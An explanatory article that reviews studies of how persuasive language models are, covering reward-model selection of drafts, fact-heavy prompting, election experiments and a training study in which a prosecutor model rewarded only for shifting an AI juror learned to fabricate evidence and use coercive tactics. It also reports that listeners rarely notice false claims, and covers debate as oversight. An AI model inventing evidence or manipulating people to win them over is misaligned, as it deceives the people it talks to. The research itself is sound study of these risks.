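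### Ways to make a model more persuasive

The researchers tested four levers: the size of the model, post-training, prompting and personalization.

The researchers measured model size by the amount of computation used in training. Among models they had post-trained for conversation in the same way, each tenfold increase in computation added 1.8 points of persuasion. Among commercial models, whose developers use different post-training, size had no reliable effect. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, released in August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points in persuasion, apparently because OpenAI had changed the post-training.

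For their own post-training, the researchers tried two methods. One was to train models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, which barely helped. The other used a reward model, a second model that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. They trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations. At each turn, the first model drafted at least twelve replies, *r*₁ to *r*₁₂, and the participant saw the one with the highest value of

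*R*(conversation so far, *r*ᵢ)

where *R* is the reward model's prediction. Suppose a participant opposes a sugar tax because it would hit poor families hardest. One draft might give figures on tooth decay, and another might explain how the revenue could pay for school meals. If the reward model predicts that the second will change the participant's opinion more, the participant never sees the first. The model that writes the drafts does not change.

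The reward model added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of two open Llama models, which started at 7.3 points according to the version of Hackenburg and colleagues' paper that *Science* accepted. The smaller Llama model rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for choosing among them to matter much.

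The researchers also randomly assigned one of eight prompts to each conversation. The information prompt, which told the model to present many facts and a lot of evidence, was the most effective. Its effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as possible. The basic prompt did better than prompts to appeal to the listener's moral values or to use deep canvassing, the empathetic method that had reduced prejudice in another experiment.

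| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) | Change in the share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computation, same post-training | 1.8 | Higher in larger models |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (Llama) | 0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Reward model (Llama) | 2.3 | −2.2 |
| Information prompt | 2.3 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.5 | −12.5 |

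Personalization added only 0.4 points. Here it meant giving the model information about the participant in advance, such as their age, party and reasons for their opinion. Models without this information could still answer what participants wrote during the conversation, so the small gain does not show that answering people's own reasons is unimportant.

### More claims and less accuracy

The more persuasive prompts tended to produce conversations with higher information density, meaning more checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion (interval 0.23 to 0.38). The researchers estimate that density explains 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effects across all conditions in the three experiments, and 75 per cent among commercial models.

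These figures do not prove that more claims made the replies more persuasive. The researchers randomly assigned the prompts, not the number of claims, and a prompt that asks for facts may also make replies more specific or more confident. Most of the reward model's gain must have come from something other than extra claims. It added 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models, which at 0.30 points each would account for about 0.35 of its 2.3 points. The rest presumably came from which arguments it chose or how it presented them.

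With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62 per cent were accurate. With other prompts it made fewer than 10, of which 78 per cent were accurate. Taking 25 and 10 as round numbers gives

- information prompt: 15.5 accurate claims and 9.5 inaccurate ones
- other prompts: 7.8 accurate claims and 2.2 inaccurate ones

The information prompt roughly doubled the number of accurate claims and quadrupled the number of inaccurate ones. Only about half of the 15 extra claims were accurate. A model that has to keep supplying facts may run out of those it can state reliably and start giving unreliable or invented ones. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

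Running out of facts cannot fully explain the inaccuracy, though. GPT-4.5 is far larger than GPT-3.5 and presumably encodes more facts, yet in one experiment more than 30 per cent of its claims were inaccurate, about 13 percentage points more than GPT-3.5's. Developers' post-training probably also affects how readily a model makes claims without the facts to support them.

Persuasion and accuracy also rose together in some cases. Larger models with the same post-training were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training the Llama models to imitate persuasive conversations made them more accurate without making them less persuasive. If that gain in accuracy adds to the reward model's effects, a model with both kinds of post-training would be about 2.6 points more persuasive than the original, and its share of accurate claims would be about 2.7 percentage points higher. The researchers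 tested this combination and found no sign that the two methods interfered with each other's effect on persuasion.

### Whether the false claims persuaded people

To test whether false claims caused the extra persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information in some conversations. Compared with the ordinary information prompt, the share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, and the persuasive effect fell by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points. By a rough calculation, the interval for the change in persuasion runs from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 0.3, so telling this model to fabricate made it little or no more persuasive.

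But the instruction hardly changed what the model did. In a conversation with 20 claims, an increase of 2.5 percentage points means half a false claim more. Telling this model to make things up was useless, but the experiment doesn't show how persuasive a conversation full of well-chosen false claims would be.

The researchers also compared all their conditions and found that, among those with the same number of claims, the ones with more false claims were not significantly more persuasive. This suggests that replacing a true claim with a false one has little effect on persuasion, as one would expect if people respond to the appearance of evidence and cannot tell whether it is true.

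If so, the cost of accuracy depends on what the model does when it cannot use a false claim. If it has a true one of equal relevance to put in its place, persuasion should hardly suffer. If it has nothing to add, it loses whatever the false claim contributed. The most extreme conditions give an idea of the size of this loss. The researchers used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations that it predicted would be most persuasive. These had an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average, and contained 22.1 claims each, of which 29.7 per cent were inaccurate. That is about 6.6 inaccurate claims. At 0.30 points per claim, removing them without replacement would cost

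6.6 × 0.30 ≈ 2 points

out of 15.9. This assumes that the link between claims and persuasion is causal and that each claim counts equally. Nobody has yet run the direct test, in which researchers would tune a model as hard as possible for persuasion while holding it to a strict standard of accuracy.

### What slowing the AI down revealed

A later study changed the amount of information more directly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had six commercial models compete with people to change opinions on ten British policies. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The AI still changed opinions by 4.6 points more than they did.

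The debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half to write each one, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. It then did no better than debaters who had practised against it (a difference of 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, roughly twice as much as their ratings of how enjoyable or understanding it was.

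The limit also made messages shorter and slower, so the drop in claims may not explain the whole loss of persuasion. If it does, the result suggests that each additional claim adds less than the one before. Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings, so each doubling adds around 2.6 points. Removing 30 per cent of the claims, about the share that was inaccurate in the most persuasive conditions of 2025, would then reduce persuasion by only about 1.3 points.

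Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75 per cent. If only true claims persuaded people, counting just those should have improved the prediction. This is modest evidence, because with 13 groups a few models that were both persuasive and inaccurate could produce the gap, but it agrees with the 2025 results. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

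Participants could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate. The share of inaccurate claims correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly linked as accurate ones to the feeling of having learned a lot. A persuader who invents evidence therefore seems to run little risk of putting people off, at least in a conversation of about 14 minutes.

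Most of the change in opinion had disappeared five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The 2024 debunking conversations showed no significant loss of effect after two months, according to the original figures, but nobody has followed those participants for as long.

### Candidates in three elections

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested AI persuasion before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. It introduced the automated accuracy scores later used in the conspiracy experiments. Each participant talked to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. The table shows how many more people said they would vote for a candidate after talking to a model supporting that candidate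 rather than the rival.

| Country | Candidate | Gain in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |

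These gains combine the effects of two opposing models, so they overstate the effect of a single model. They are also changes in what people said they would do, and Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues told some models not to use facts or evidence. When models argued for Poilievre, the share of people intending to vote for him rose by 7.2 points in ordinary conversations but by only 2.5 points under this instruction. For Carney and the two Polish candidates, the instruction did not significantly change the effect on voting intentions. Facts therefore help to persuade voters, but the evidence is less clear than in *Just the facts*, where belief in conspiracy theories did not fall without facts. Choosing a candidate also depends on values and loyalties, which a model can appeal to without giving evidence.

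In all three countries, models arguing for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims, according to Nature Asia. Discussing the study in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warned that gaps in models' knowledge may lead them to spread falsehoods unevenly, even when told to be truthful. Such an instruction can only stop a model from making claims it recognises as false.

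The less accurate side had no consistent advantage or disadvantage. Trump and Nawrocki gained less than their opponents and Poilievre gained more, but all three pairs of intervals overlap. This is weak evidence about the effect of accuracy because the candidates differ in so many other ways. Still, if false claims were much more or much less persuasive than true ones, the less accurate side might have gained consistently more, or consistently less, than its opponents.

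### Training on persuasion alone

None of these studies changed how a model writes by rewarding it directly for participants' reactions. The 2025 reward model only chose between drafts. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) did train models on persuasive success, but the listener was another AI model.

They built a game from 1,221 criminal trials held at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. A small language model plays the prosecutor and gets a fixed list of evidence. It has three turns to convince a larger model, which plays a juror, to convict. The prosecutor's score is, apart from a small bonus for correct formatting,

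juror's final belief in guilt − juror's initial belief in guilt

Because the evidence is fixed, the researchers can count as fabricated any evidence that the prosecutor adds to the list.

One model playing a prosecutor faced a stubborn juror whose belief started at 10 on a scale from 0 to 100. It moved that belief by 49 points before training and 86 afterwards, close to the maximum possible shift of 90. Its fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six, although nobody had told it to lie. The trained models also fabricated more when they played an estate agent or a nutritionist, roles they had not been trained for.

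Many honest tactics, such as logical argument, were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, but the score gave them no advantage over fabrication.

To discourage dishonest and coercive tactics, the researchers then took 0.3 off the prosecutor's score for each kind it used, with belief measured from 0 to 1. A speech that moved the juror by 0.8 with two kinds of these tactics now scored 0.2, less than an honest speech that moved the juror by 0.5. The penalty cut the use of these tactics by more than half, but it also made training much less effective. In the smaller of two models, the change in the juror's belief grew by only about 27 per cent, compared with about 75 per cent without the penalty, although the starting prompts differed slightly. The compromise was better when the prosecutor first learned from honest speeches by a stronger model. It used fewer of these tactics,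 and the change in belief grew by 31 per cent in the smaller model and 49 per cent in the larger one.

Honesty made the model substantially less persuasive in this game, but the size of the loss depended partly on whether the model had good examples of honest persuasion to learn from. The figures combine lying with coercion, which the penalty reduced more, so they do not isolate the effect of accuracy on persuasion. People may also respond differently from an AI juror.

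Some of the fabrications were probably mistakes, because the prosecutors became worse during training at recognising that their own claims had no basis in the evidence. But when the researchers trained them to spot fabrications, they learned to do so almost perfectly and still used about as many dishonest and coercive tactics. Being able to spot a false claim evidently does not stop a model from making it when doing so raises its score.

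Defining the forbidden tactics in the prompt was not enough either. The models used them slightly less at first but soon returned to them during training. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) found a similar weakness in a small model that wrote informative text with no persuasive goal. When the prompt demanded complete accuracy, none of the model's answers were fully accurate. After the model was trained to meet such demands, 23.6 per cent were.

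### Opinions, conspiracies and the supply of true claims

The estimated loss of one or two points for political opinions is much smaller than the 7 points GPT-4o lost when it was instructed to be truthful while promoting conspiracy theories. The difference in subject probably explains much of this gap. A policy such as a higher tax on flights is not true or false, and there is usually honest evidence both for and against it. A model promoting a false conspiracy theory has fewer true claims to use, as does an Old Bailey prosecutor with a short list of evidence.

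The two figures also measure different things. The truth instruction made GPT-4o abandon some conversations and change its arguments in others, whereas the calculation for political opinions only removes false claims. The prompt that Costello and colleagues used for comparison allowed made-up claims, but the information prompt called for high-quality facts, so nobody had requested most of the false claims about politics.

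Making many claims does not always lower accuracy. GPT-4o's accuracy still averaged 89 in an experiment where it argued against conspiracy theories and each conversation contained roughly 40 claims, though the counting methods differ. Conspiracy theories have so many published rebuttals that a model can make many claims before it runs out of true ones, but it may run out after ten on an obscure question about British housing policy.

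### When someone argues back

In all these experiments, people heard from one persuader at a time. An opponent could point out false claims and supply omitted facts, which might make telling the truth more of an advantage.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two models that had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who had not read the story chose between them. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without a debate. The researchers made the debaters more persuasive partly by generating several arguments and picking the one a model predicted would convince the judge, much as the reward model did in the political experiments. Here, more persuasive debaters led judges to more correct answers.

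The debaters could also quote the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. People who discuss politics or conspiracy theories with a chatbot rarely have a check like that.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with AI judges on a wider range of tasks. Stronger debaters still made the judges more accurate, but by less than in earlier studies. Debate clearly beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had read a text that the judge had not, but results on other tasks were mixed.
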